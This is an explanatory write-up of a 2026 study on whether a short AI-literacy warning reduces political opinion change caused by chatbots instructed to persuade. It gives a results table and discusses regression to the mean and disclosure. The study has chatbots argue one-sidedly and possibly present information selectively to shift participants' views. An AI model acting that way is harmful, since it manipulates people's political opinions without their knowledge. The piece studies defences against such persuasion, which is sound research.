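Alshomary and colleagues wanted persuasive software to be open with its users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments from September 2026 that tested a simple form of openness. Participants gave their opinion on a political subject, had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, randomly chosen participants read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

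| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| Model | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
| Subject | Housing policy | One of 15 political questions |
| Effect of the general warning, in points | −1.81 (−2.89 to −0.74) | −3.23 (−6.51 to 0.04) |
| Effect when participants also learned the side | Not tested | −3.50 (−6.93 to −0.06) |

Learning which side the chatbot was on made no detectable difference beyond the general warning (P = 0.86). Across both experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5) but did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

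This interval understates the uncertainty in the size of the reduction. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side, but the interval for that estimate runs from 0.5 to 16.3. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the warnings' effects in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of 8.42. The two calculations weight the individual results differently, so they needn't agree.

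Persuasion also explains only part of the opinion change. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time, whatever they have read. If that tendency accounts for part of the 8.42 points, the warnings removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than of the total change.

Orchinik and Rand did not test tailored messages or the disclosure that Alshomary and colleagues had called for, which is telling people that a chatbot has information about them. They also leave open how to protect people from manipulation without making them resist accurate information. A mediator's chatbot might lose as much influence from such a warning as a manipulator's. A manipulator has no reason to display the warning, so the company that runs the chatbot would have to.
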